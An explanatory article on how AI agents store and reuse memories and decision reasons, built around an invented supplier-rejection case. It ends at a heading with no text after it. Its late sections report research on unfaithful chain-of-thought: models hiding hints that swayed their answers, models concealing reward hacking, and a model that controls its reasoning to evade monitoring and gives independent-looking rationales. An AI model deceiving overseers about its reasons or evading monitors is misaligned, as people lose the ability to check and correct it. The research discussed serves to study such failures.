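# Storing the reasoning behind an AI agent's outputs, and the risks of reusing memory without it

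## What an AI agent's memory keeps and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and chooses what to do next. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a widely used framework for describing such systems, calls this "stateless". On each call, the model can use only what is in its trained parameters or its context window, the text it can read in one call. Developers therefore give agents a memory store, a set of records outside the model. In later sessions, software copies some of those records into the context window without changing the model's parameters.

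In an invented example, a company's purchasing agent looks into a supplier in March, finds that its safety certificate has expired, and rejects it. The agent's memory store keeps only the sentence "do not use this supplier". The supplier renews its certificate in May. In June, someone asks the agent to find a source for the same parts, and the sentence returns to the context window without the reason for the rejection.

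Some researchers propose storing the reasons for a decision along with the decision. This raises the questions of what a later agent gains from having the reasons and what goes wrong when an agent reuses a conclusion, a permission or an old solution without them.

### How a note gets into memory and out again

A piece of work leaves behind a trajectory: the full sequence of messages, tool calls, results and revisions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a long survey of the field, write it as

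τ = (s₀, o₀, a₀, s₁, o₁, a₁, …, s_T)

where each s is a state of the agent's environment, each o is what the agent observes and each a is what it does. The March trajectory would include the lookup that returned the certificate's expiry date, the pages on competing suppliers, and the message that announced the rejection. It would not necessarily include the thinking in between. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave the model's internal reasoning out of the formula, and some commercial systems drop it in practice. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of developer documentation, describes a multi-step conversation in which the input and output of each step carry over to the next while the system discards the reasoning tokens, the text that the model generates on its way to an answer. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide to the older models o3 and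 o4-mini, adds that users see this reasoning only as a summary. So part of the "why" can disappear before anyone has decided what to remember.

Hu and colleagues describe writing to the store as a selective step, in which the system extracts whatever looks useful for later from material such as tool results, partial plans and self-evaluations. The system has to make this selection before it knows what will be needed. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example. Claude decides what is worth saving, and users can also ask it to remember things, such as "always use pnpm, not npm" (two rival tools for installing software packages). In a later session, Claude can follow that instruction but has no way to tell whether the reason for it was a bug, a company rule or someone's personal preference.

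According to LangChain, which makes software for building agents, memories may also be worse when an agent writes them in the middle of a task, because it has to divide its effort between the memories and the task. Writing them in a separate background process avoids this, but the new information won't be available to other sessions until that process runs.

The writing step can also change the meaning of what it keeps. AI Engineer's *Agent Memory*, an overview from a conference organiser, relays a report of a user who had discussed Thailand and Turkey as alternative destinations. The stored profile listed both as visited, although the user went only to Thailand. A date stamp would not have fixed this error, because the problem was not the memory's age.

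A note may change after it is stored. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, treat agent memory as a data-management problem and list the usual maintenance: resolving contradictions between entries, evicting entries when space runs out, and merging redundant ones into denser summaries. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes what repeated summarising could do to an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its 350 interactions have been compressed at least three times. A first-day instruction such as "never call the production database directly" may survive one compression but be gone by the third, because it came up only once. The numbers are illustrative, though Du thinks they mirror reported problems with real assistants. The supplier note could have lost its reason the same way, if the agent originally wrote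 "rejected for the March order, certificate expired" and a later clean-up shortened it.

Retrieval is the step that decides whether any of this matters. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, slightly simplified, the agent retrieves a signal m from its store M, given its current observation o and its task Q, and then acts on that signal:

m = R(M, o, Q)

a = π(o, m, Q)

R is the retrieval procedure and π is the agent's policy, meaning the model together with whatever turns its output into actions. The store M does not appear in the second line, so a record that retrieval misses has no effect on the action. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of its memory index at the start of a session, whichever limit comes first, and leaves the more detailed topic files on disk until Claude opens them. If the ban on the supplier is in the index and the explanation is in a topic file, Claude can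 easily start a session with the ban loaded and never read the explanation.

Finally, the model also loses information when it reads what has reached its context window. Du notes that a model's attention is spread over everything in the window, and that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material near either end. Anthropic warns that Claude treats its memory files as context and that nothing enforces them. If two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

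Agent memory differs from ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up passages in a fixed collection of documents before it answers, because an agent writes much of its own collection. Du stresses that this creates a loop in which earlier decisions shape the notes and the notes shape later decisions, so one bad entry can affect many later steps.

### Facts, episodes and procedures

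Most papers sort long-term memory into three kinds, with names borrowed from psychology. Semantic (factual) memory holds what is known, episodic memory holds what happened, and procedural memory holds how to do things. In the supplier case, "the certificate expired on 28 February" is a fact, the March review with its circumstances and outcome is an episode, and "check the certificate before asking for a quotation" is a procedure. The usual list also includes working memory, which covers the information active in the current task.

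A procedure may be a line of instructions or a piece of runnable code. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* also counts the agent's program and the model's trained parameters as procedural memory. It describes writing to procedural memory as much riskier than writing to the other kinds, since a bad edit can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

Information can move from one kind of memory to another. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. A system might condense those three episodes into one fact, that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. Du adds that this rarely happens automatically, so developers have to prompt for it or write rules that trigger it.

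The scheme is convenient but imprecise. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) calls it a useful idealization even for human memory, and Hu and colleagues prefer to divide memory into factual, experiential and working memory. A memory such as "Do not use this supplier" is hard to place in the scheme, because it is worded as a rule but comes from a single episode, and a typical system would probably file it as a fact about the supplier.

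The label also gives only limited guidance on what should happen to an entry later. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the 2023 framework for grouping facts and experiences under long-term memory without giving them different rules for updating. It proposes that a fact should stand until newer evidence supersedes it, while an experience should fade unless the system turns it into something more durable. This helps with part of the supplier case. The May renewal supersedes the fact that the certificate is out of date, and the episode needs no correction because it will always be true that the agent rejected the supplier in March. The ban is harder to place because it is a conclusion based on the certificate being out of date, and the three-way division doesn't track which entries depend on which others.

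### What a later agent can infer from one sentence

In June, the agent can infer from the bare sentence in its context window that an earlier session ended with a decision against the supplier, presumably for a reason. That is some evidence of a problem with the supplier, so if the agent had to guess, it should guess that there is one.

But it can't tell whether the problem was a lapsed certificate, a late delivery or fraud, which call for different behaviour. Nor can it tell whether the sentence covers every purchase or only the March order, whether a manager imposed the ban or the agent reached it alone, or what would end it. If the agent finds the renewed certificate while preparing the order, the renewal looks like a point in favour of a banned supplier. The agent has no particular reason to connect it to the ban, because the sentence doesn't mention certificates. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark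 for outdated memories, concentrates on cases like this, in which a new observation makes an old memory obsolete without sharing similar wording.

That leaves the agent with three options. It can obey the sentence and risk passing over a supplier that is now acceptable. It can ignore the sentence and risk discovering that the reason was fraud. Or it can repeat the March investigation, which takes as much work as having no memory of it.

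Adding "because its safety certificate has expired" helps a good deal, since the agent now has one specific thing to look up. But the certificate may have been one objection among several, and somebody still has to look up its status.

A link to the original evidence does not replace that check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) distinguishes the source record, the one-line memory a system derived from it, the link between the two, and the current record. It calls a memory stale when the current record withdraws what the memory states. The link to the source record remains correct even then. An agent that traced the supplier ban to the March certificate would find the ban fully supported, and would learn of the renewal only if the archive also returned the May record.

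### Output, log, rationale and decision record

Saying that an agent "stored its reasoning" can mean several things. The table gives four of them for the March decision.

| What the store holds | In the supplier case |
|---|---|
| Output: what the agent produced | "Do not use this supplier." |
| Log: the events, in order | 09:14, opened the supplier's file. 09:15, registry returned an expiry date of 28 February. 09:17, opened a page of delivery reviews. 09:21, sent the rejection. |
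| Rationale: the reasons given | "I rejected the supplier because its safety certificate had expired." |
| Decision record: the decision together with what it rests on | The rejection, the expired certificate as its premise, the registry entry as evidence, the alternatives, the purchases it applies to, and what happened afterwards |

A complete log can still leave an agent's decision unexplained. The log above shows the agent reading about deliveries four minutes before the rejection, but a reader can't tell from the times alone whether the reviews played any part. A log does let a reader check the agent's claims about events. AI Engineer points out that an agent's statement that an operation succeeded cannot stand in for the observed outcome, and this also applies to the claim "I sent the rejection".

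The rationale identifies one event as the reason for the decision, which the log does not do. But the agent writes the rationale, so it may not give the reasons that produced the decision. Rationales and outputs are particularly easy to confuse because an answer often contains its own justification ("we rejected them because…"). A store that keeps such an answer whole also keeps a rationale by accident, and loses it if a later summary cuts that sentence.

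A decision record separates the same material into fields. The most important one here is the premise, a claim the conclusion depends on. If the premise doesn't hold, the conclusion needs to be reviewed. Because the premise has its own field, a program can find every decision that depended on the certificate, and the June agent has a specific claim to check. But a well-formed record can still contain a mistaken premise or an invented reason, and software that checks the fields will accept it.

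### What similarity search finds

Agents commonly look things up in their stores by similarity. The software converts each note into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and converts the current request in the same way. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* states what the numbers are for: the distance between two of these lists measures how related the two texts are. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between the request q and a note m,

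cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

which approaches 1 as the two point in the same direction. The system ranks the notes by this score and passes the top few to the model. (LangChain warns readers not to confuse this technique, called semantic search, with semantic memory. One is a way of finding text and the other is a kind of content.)

Nothing in the formula refers to truth, time or circumstances. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives an example in which a store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later date, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". If someone asks which team Sagan, a cyclist, rides for now, both sentences match the question about equally well, so small differences in wording decide which ranks first. More generally, according to Du, a store of embeddings can be used to answer "what's most similar?" but not "what caused what?"

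Sorting the matches by date is a sensible fix for Sagan's team, because the two sentences give successive values of a single fact. It helps less in the supplier case, because the ban and the certificate renewal are separate facts. A search for the supplier's name might return both, with the newer renewal first, but the model would still have to work out that the renewal removes the reason for the ban. AI Engineer notes that the later of two reports may come from the less authoritative source, so the newer one isn't always better.

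A note can be up to date and still not apply to the case at hand. A near-identical preference that belongs to a different person will get a very high similarity score. AI Engineer's remedy is to separate eligibility from ranking. The system first excludes records with the wrong subject, status or circumstances, then ranks the rest by usefulness, so a high similarity score can't get an ineligible record included.

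*Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes a softer version, in which the retriever scores each candidate memory for relevance and for whether it is still usable, then combines the two scores. The usability score is trained on pairs, each made up of a currently valid memory and an outdated or conflicting one that may look much the same. The retriever judges usability from the current state of the memory store. In the supplier's case, that state would have to include the connection between the ban and the certificate, which nobody wrote down in March.

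## What to record about a decision

Several recent proposals from researchers, investors and software vendors would have the agent record the link between the supplier ban and the certificate, along with much else. So far, they rest more on argument than on measurement.

### Recent proposals for keeping the "why"

Wedel (2025), in *Contextual Memory Intelligence*, argues that AI memory systems rarely keep the reasoning behind a choice, and that organisations have the same problem. After a planning meeting, somebody saves a document to a shared site, and hardly anyone opens it again or updates it when its assumptions change. Wedel proposes keeping the reasons, the discarded options and the circumstances, and labelling each piece of context by type, source, scope and state (stable, outdated, contested or still changing). The state label would let a system mark the supplier ban as contested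 in May, before anyone had decided whether to lift it.

Wedel backs the diagnosis with a literature review and a table that rates four fields on what they store. The ratings are Wedel's own judgement, not measurements, and one seems too harsh. The table gives knowledge management no credit for storing the reasons for decisions, although software teams have kept such records since at least 2011 and Wedel's own text lists decision records among the field's tools.

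In business, this idea is called a context graph. Neo4j, a company that sells graph databases, traces it to *AI's Trillion-Dollar Opportunity*, a December 2025 essay by Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital. The basic unit is the decision trace, a record of what went into one decision: the inputs, the policy that applied, any exception to it, the precedents, the approver and the reasons. A context graph links many traces to each other and to the people, accounts and policies they concern. In Neo4j's example, an ordinary database records that a customer's credit limit is $50,000 but not why someone chose that amount.

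Neo4j has also built a demonstration in which a bank customer asks for a $25,000 increase in her credit limit. The agent retrieves her accounts and three earlier rejections, searches for similar cases, looks up the relevant policies, and recommends either rejecting the request or passing it to a senior reviewer. This shows that an agent can find and use decision traces, but Neo4j doesn't compare the recommendation with one made without them. Worryingly, the earlier rejections count as reasons for the new one. If one of them was a mistake, the graph would make the agent more likely to repeat it.

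The main promoters of context graphs are investors and database vendors who stand to profit from them. In Foundation Capital's follow-up essay, *Context graphs, one month in*, Garg names five of the firm's portfolio companies that are building context graphs, including PlayerZero. Neo4j's panel description, *Exploring Context Graphs*, lists Gupta alongside PlayerZero's Animesh Koratana. The idea may still be right, but the claim that decision traces become more valuable as they accumulate is so far an untested sales argument.

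Garg concedes the most common objection, that software can record what people did but can't observe why they did it. He proposes recording the policy, the evidence, the exception and the approver, then inferring the reasons from patterns over many cases. This provides weaker evidence of the reasons than the label "decision trace" suggests. If the purchasing agent had looked up a certificate before each of ten rejections, the pattern would suggest that certificates matter to it, but wouldn't show that it made this particular rejection because of the certificate rather than the delivery reviews.

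Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, take on a narrower problem, the confusion between what an agent has observed and what it believes. Their system, Hindsight, sorts memories into four stores: facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, its opinions, and neutral summaries of people and things. An opinion has the form

(t, c, τ)

where t is the text, c is a confidence score between 0 and 1, and τ is the time at which the agent formed the opinion. One of their examples is "Python is better for data science because of libraries like pandas", with c = 0.85. The system adjusts c when it stores evidence for or against the opinion.

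In the supplier case, the expiry date would go into the first store and the rejection into the second. Any conclusion that the supplier was unreliable would go into the third, separate from the facts. But the formula has no separate place for premises. The opinion about Python includes its reason only because the reason happens to be in the text. Hindsight does link memories in a graph, sometimes causally, so a renewed certificate could lower the agent's confidence that the supplier is unreliable if the system had extracted the right link in March.

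On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversation histories, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% with Hindsight, against 39% when the same model read the full history. The gain comes from the whole system, including four search methods, so these scores don't show how much the separate store for opinions contributed. Three of the seven authors work for Vectorize.io, which sells such systems.

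### Older records and why they went stale

Records of this kind predate AI agents. In *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970), Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed laying out a discussion as issues, positions and arguments. The issue might be "Who should supply the parts in March?", each candidate supplier would be a position, and the expired certificate would be an argument against one of them. This format keeps the rejected alternatives automatically, because a losing position stays next to the winning one. But somebody has to sort the discussion into these categories, usually while trying to take part in it.

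Software teams use a lighter format, the architecture decision record. Michael Nygard coined the term in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) for a text file of one or two pages with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. If a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old file and marks it as superseded, with a reference to the replacement. Nygard argues that without these records, a newcomer to a project must either obey an unexplained decision or ignore it, which is the choice the June agent faced. The format has no section for rejected alternatives, though a writer can mention them under context.

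The evidence for the format consists of testimonials. Nygard's colleagues had used it for about three months, and the six to ten developers who had passed through those projects all said they appreciated the context. Runde and Keeling describe the need for it at IBM, where Runde spent two months sifting through requirements and chasing people by chat, email and phone to find out what the team could build.

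*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, describes where a piece of data or a thing came from. It covers entities (such as documents), activities that use and produce them, and agents, meaning any person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. In these terms, the March review used a registry entry and a page of delivery reviews, and it generated a rejection. Whether the rejection derived from the delivery reviews is a separate claim. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. The standard deliberately doesn't specify when a derivation exists. An AI agent can use it to record that the certificate influenced the rejection, but somebody still has to know that it did. The standard also has no core relation for an option that nobody took.

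Nygard argues that earlier documentation failed because teams never update large documents and nobody reads them. Forrester, a technology research firm, puts more weight on upkeep in *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, its reply to the context-graph essay. Companies have kept inventories of their software and its dependencies for decades, but those inventories are routinely out of date, and recorded reasons could go stale too. Forrester describes a cycle in which stale data leads a company to invest in the wrong places, problems build up unnoticed, surprise failures follow, people stop trusting the data, and the company spends even less on maintaining it.

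Another difficulty is that the person who writes a record seldom benefits from it. The benefit comes months later, often to somebody else. Agents reduce this problem because they can write records as a by-product of their work, and I expect most of the practical case for the new proposals to rest on that. Forrester replies that storing things was never the hard part, and that a person still has to review and approve the result.

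### The supplier rejection as a full record

The table sets out the March decision as a complete record. The details beyond those already given are invented.

| Field | Entry | Later mistake it prevents | Cost of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Do not place the March parts order with this supplier. | Reading one refusal as a permanent ban | Almost none, since the agent writes this anyway |
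| Date | 11 March, 09:21 | Taking an old finding for a current one | None, since software adds it |
| Premises and sources | (1) The safety certificate expired on 28 February (registry entry, read at 09:15, copy saved). (2) Company policy requires a valid certificate for these parts (purchasing policy, version 7). Delivery reviews: opened, not relied on. | Missing the connection when a new certificate appears | High, since the agent must pick out what mattered and link it to evidence |
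| Alternatives rejected | Wait for a renewal: the supplier gave no date. Order now and let the certificate follow: policy forbids it. | Investigating the same dead ends again | Moderate, and much higher if left until later |
| Scope | This order only. Not the supplier's other products, and not later orders. | Extending the refusal to purchases nobody considered | One sentence, but it takes judgement about future cases |
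| Authority | The agent, which may turn down a supplier for a single order. Only the purchasing manager can bar a supplier altogether. | Mistaking the agent's choice for a manager's order | Low if permissions are in software, high if someone gave them by phone |
| Confidence | High that the certificate had expired. Low that no renewal was under way. | Repeating a guess as a finding | Little to write, a lot to check |
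| Expected result | A second supplier delivers by 25 March at a price 8% higher. | Rewriting the aim to fit what happened | One sentence |
| Actual result | Added 28 March: delivered on 27 March at the agreed price. | Repeating a choice that turned out badly | High, since someone must come back weeks later |
| Review trigger | A valid certificate appears in the registry, or the policy on certificates changes. | Keeping the refusal after its reason has gone | One sentence, plus a regular check of the registry |

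With this record, the June agent can see that the new order is outside the scope of the March decision, so the ban doesn't apply. The agent still has to look up the certificate, but it doesn't have to repeat the rest of the investigation.

The entry for premises has two parts because an expired certificate doesn't rule out a supplier unless some policy requires a valid one. If the company dropped that policy, the rejection would lose its support even though the certificate was still out of date. An agent that had recorded only the expired certificate would miss this. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026), which tests links between facts and decisions, stresses that the usefulness of these links depends on how completely the system has extracted them.

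Scope needs its own field because a rule can be valid without applying. Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DNative-Twin*, a system for reconstructing agents' decisions, define applicability separately from validity. An item v applies in the current state S only if S satisfies both the item's scope and its preconditions:

App(v, S) = 1 if and only if S ⊨ scope(v) ∧ precondition(v)

The paper's example is a purchasing rule that is still current but covers only orders below a certain value. If the system can't turn a condition written in ordinary language into a test, it sends the case for review instead of assuming that the rule applies.

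The two fields for results guard against hindsight only if the agent writes the expected result first. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs the model that writes its memories not to use a later outcome to invent reasoning that was unavailable at the time. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) warns that a successful task does not validate every assumption behind it. For example, the second supplier's delivery does not show whether the first supplier's certificate had expired.

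Confidence is the field most likely to be uninformative. A score of 0.9 is meaningful only if about nine in ten of the claims that get this score turn out to be true, and checking this requires a history of results. Until that history exists, "high" and "low" are better labels because they don't imply a precision that nobody has tested.

Working systems tend to store much less than this. Each record in *Grounding Agent Memory* has a category, a confidence level, a short scope and a single claim. *Remembering Is Not Enough* stores a one-line rule with conditions for using or avoiding it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) comes closer to the full version. It stores each key decision with its support and labels the case as a success or a failure.

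### Tests of richer records

Pang and colleagues describe two purchasing runs that both end in "approve". In one, the agent reads a current supplier alert, applies the right policy and gets a successful response from the budget tool. In the other, the alert is stale, the budget check times out and somebody informally overrides the process. To tell such runs apart, they propose a minimum record that includes the object of the decision, the evidence, a policy or other piece of knowledge, the agent or tool call, the authorised actor, the source of that actor's authority, and the outcome or a note that it is still pending.

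Pang and colleagues tested how well different records could be used to answer five questions about dependencies in seven constructed cases. Accuracy was 6% with only the final output, 14% with an ordered log, 20% with a structural comparison of runs, and 100% with the full graph. The gap is less decisive than it looks because, as they acknowledge, the poorer records lacked some of the information needed to answer the questions. The test shows that a system can retrieve fields it has stored, but not that a later agent makes better decisions with them.

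Two of their smaller results also bear on what to record. The public business logs they used contained no grants of authority and no machine-readable rules on when a policy applies, so the researchers added them. When two separately prompted language models labeled 20 cases from the log text alone, they agreed only 55% of the time. This supports recording authority and policy when the decision happens, because reconstructing them later is unreliable. In another test, a check that used only the graph's structure classed all 40 cases of an unrecorded tool timeout as harmless. The purchasing agent should therefore record a failed registry lookup as carefully as a successful one.

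*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) reports contrary evidence. Its benchmark of 71 scenarios gives an agent corrections while it works on one company, then tests whether it applies them to another. A system that retrieved raw pieces of past sessions reached 55% compliance. One that turned corrections into short commands, and delivered each command when it became relevant, reached 95% while adding about a tenth as much text to the context window. Adding a one-sentence reason to each command left compliance flat or slightly lower on every model tested, apparently because the model sometimes considered the reason and overrode the command.

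This is the most direct evidence against giving agents reasons along with rules, though the same team built the benchmark and the systems it compares. The benchmark mostly rewards following a correction that still holds, so overriding one usually lowers the score. In June, however, the purchasing agent should override the ban. The finding is a good argument against attaching a reason to every instruction, but it leaves open whether agents do better when the store keeps the reasons and supplies them only once a review trigger fires.

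### The case against recording everything

Recording a decision takes resources even when an agent does the writing. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system used about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to capture the lessons of one scenario. Shorter prompts saved that many tokens after about four later queries, so recording a decision that nobody consults again is a net loss. Documentation is a heavier burden for people, and Foundation Capital accepts that asking them to document their reasoning every time isn't realistic.

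Even a policy of recording everything would miss some decisions. Forrester points out that people settle many important matters, such as pricing exceptions and supply chain substitutions, in phone calls and hallway conversations. A store fed by software will therefore overrepresent the decisions people make in software. Wedel raises the related question of whose reasoning such a system preserves and whose it leaves out.

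Finding and processing stored records are bigger problems than disk space. The supplier record above runs to about 150 words, compared with five for the original note. At the 50 interactions a day in Du's example, full records would add 7,500 words a day, and the agent would have to find the relevant ones among them. In Pang and colleagues' tests, median processing time rose from 0.8 seconds for 500 cases to 8.9 seconds for 5,000.

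Reasons also tend to be more sensitive than decisions. In Neo4j's demonstration, the explanation for refusing the customer includes an old fraud flag and the country risk of her employer. Foundation Capital leaves open who should be able to search such material and how long a company should keep it. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) adds that combining previously separate knowledge in one system has security consequences. Pang and colleagues' partial remedy is to store a controlled reference to a sensitive document instead of its contents. That would help if the purchasing manager had suspected the supplier of fraud, since an unproven accusation shouldn't be available to every agent in the company.

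Forrester warns of a "write-only log" that collects everything and is never pruned. Keeping paper files that nobody read was mostly a waste of effort. Unread records are more dangerous with agents, because a search can return an entry that no person has looked at for years, and the agent may treat it as a precedent.

Nygard avoided much of this by recording only decisions that affect a system's structure or are otherwise significant. *Architecture Decision Record*, a later guide to the format, recommends a single page with links to any supporting material. A similar limit would suit agents. A decision needs a full record if it will constrain later work and rests on something that could change. The supplier rejection meets both conditions. The agent's choice to open the registry before the delivery reviews can stay in the log.

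## Whether the recorded reasons are the real ones

The full record of the supplier decision includes the line "Delivery reviews: opened, not relied on." The log can confirm that the agent opened the reviews, but not that it didn't rely on them. If a bad review did sway the agent, the record has the wrong premise and the wrong trigger for revisiting the decision, because a renewed certificate wouldn't remove the real objection.

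A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is faithful if it states the factors that actually influenced the answer. Researchers can't easily identify those factors by examining the model itself, so in many tests they introduce one and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Planting a hint

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their written explanations.

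Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, runs a recent version of the test. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without any hint. It then answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hint counts as an influence only if

a_hint ≠ a_base and a_hint = a_target

where a_base is the answer without the hint, a_hint is the answer with it, and a_target is the option the hint points to. Another language model then reads the reasoning in the influenced cases and judges whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is

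faithfulness rate = (influenced cases that acknowledge the hint) / (all influenced cases)

The score falls when a model switches from B to C after the professor's hint, then justifies C with a page of chemistry and never mentions the professor. It doesn't change if the model ignores the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. It used six kinds of hints and questions from MMLU and GPQA, two academic multiple-choice tests. According to Young, Claude acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail isn't a sign of accuracy. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward disclosed this in their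 reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These rates are poor, but older kinds of model did worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one test, 59% in another, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the Anthropic study, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The scores vary too much for any of them to serve as the probability that a particular stored reason is false.

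### Newer results

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, which produced 10,276 influenced cases. The faithfulness rate averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful.

Models acknowledged a hint framed as unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in a previous conversation only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any written hint. This is worrying for agent memory, because memory stores routinely give models their earlier conclusions.

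The results also depend on the judge. Young's second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to three other models, gave an average of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while the main judge gave 53.9%. One likely reason is that a model can mention the professor and then claim to have reached the same answer independently. A keyword search accepts that, whereas the main judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young didn't compare either method with human labels.

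A memory system that saves only the final explanation will often lose influences that the reasoning disclosed. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Similarly, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer left it out. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but that goes further than the evidence, since the prompt asked models to select one option and a short answer leaves out most things.

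*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without planted hints, which real tasks don't contain, by looking for inconsistent behaviour on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether supplier A is more reliable than supplier B and when asked whether B is more reliable than A, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments is a poor account of what produced the answer. The paper finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models on such tests, but not entirely faithful.

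### GPT-6 Astra

The most recent evidence on a leading commercial model is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI says these findings come largely from adversarial tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

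Some of the decline also appears without such instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and answers a question about Astra's behavior, such as whether a planted change affected its answer. Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length. The gap remained in two tests because the planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale".

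In one of those two tests, which used health questions that include a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Young's models usually disclosed more in their reasoning than in their answers, so a developer can't assume that either text is always the better one to keep. Storing both is safest when both are available.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded only 1.7% of the time. In one example, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly. A memory store that kept Astra's written reasoning would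 record this unrelated text as the reason for the answer.

### What a false reason does once it is stored

A wrong explanation in an answer misleads whoever reads it, and an agent that stores the explanation can treat it as a premise in later sessions.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents that write a note after each failed attempt and read their notes before the next one. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In 16 task environments the notes had become repetitive, and none of the 121 notes there named the task's object. In the most extreme case, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes discussed a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator restated the correct task at every attempt.

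To find out whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with the memory wiped before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts now took one each. The agent still didn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts, including the one with the mug. So the false notes held the agent back on two tasks, but most of the tasks were too hard for the model.

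Dixit and colleagues then had a program extract the failed actions and the simulator's responses from the log, and gave these to the agent in place of its own diagnosis. The share of notes naming the right object rose to 86%. The new prompt also restated the task, which probably explains part of the gain. The agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. These experiments mostly used GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time, so this error may be rare in current systems.

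A mistake stored in memory can affect an agent's output even when the agent recognises the correct answer. In a case study from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a maths problem, the agent recognised that the answer was 61 but still doubled it and gave 122.

False reasons could also accumulate. Suppose the June agent reads "do not use this supplier" and rejects the supplier again because of that sentence, but gives slow deliveries as the reason. The store now holds two rejections that appear to have independent reasons, and a third agent would reasonably find the case against the supplier stronger. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence, but it is plausible because models usually don't acknowledge when a previous answer has influenced them.

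### Reasons written after the outcome

Explanations written after the result is known create a separate problem. On 28 March, the purchasing agent learns that the second supplier has delivered. If it waits until then to record why it rejected the first supplier, it may claim that it chose the more dependable of the two. But on 11 March it didn't know how either supplier would perform on this order. The explanation presents a later result as a reason for the earlier decision, and a future agent might conclude from it that the purchasing process is good at predicting reliability.

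The notes in Dixit and colleagues' experiments are also explanations after the fact. The agent knew it had failed and had to work out why, often from only a pass-or-fail result. In three settings with that kind of feedback, notes became repetitive in 32% to 82% of the cases examined, compared with 17% on programming problems, where test results show which check failed. The settings differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole difference, but an agent plausibly guesses more when it has less information.

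Timestamps can expose some of these errors. If the agent claims to have acted on the second supplier's delivery record, the log should include a read of that record before the agent sent the rejection at 09:21. If there is no such entry, the claim needs some other source, such as an older memory or the model's training. Passing this check doesn't confirm that the claim is true, as the delivery reviews show.

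### The case for keeping the reasoning anyway

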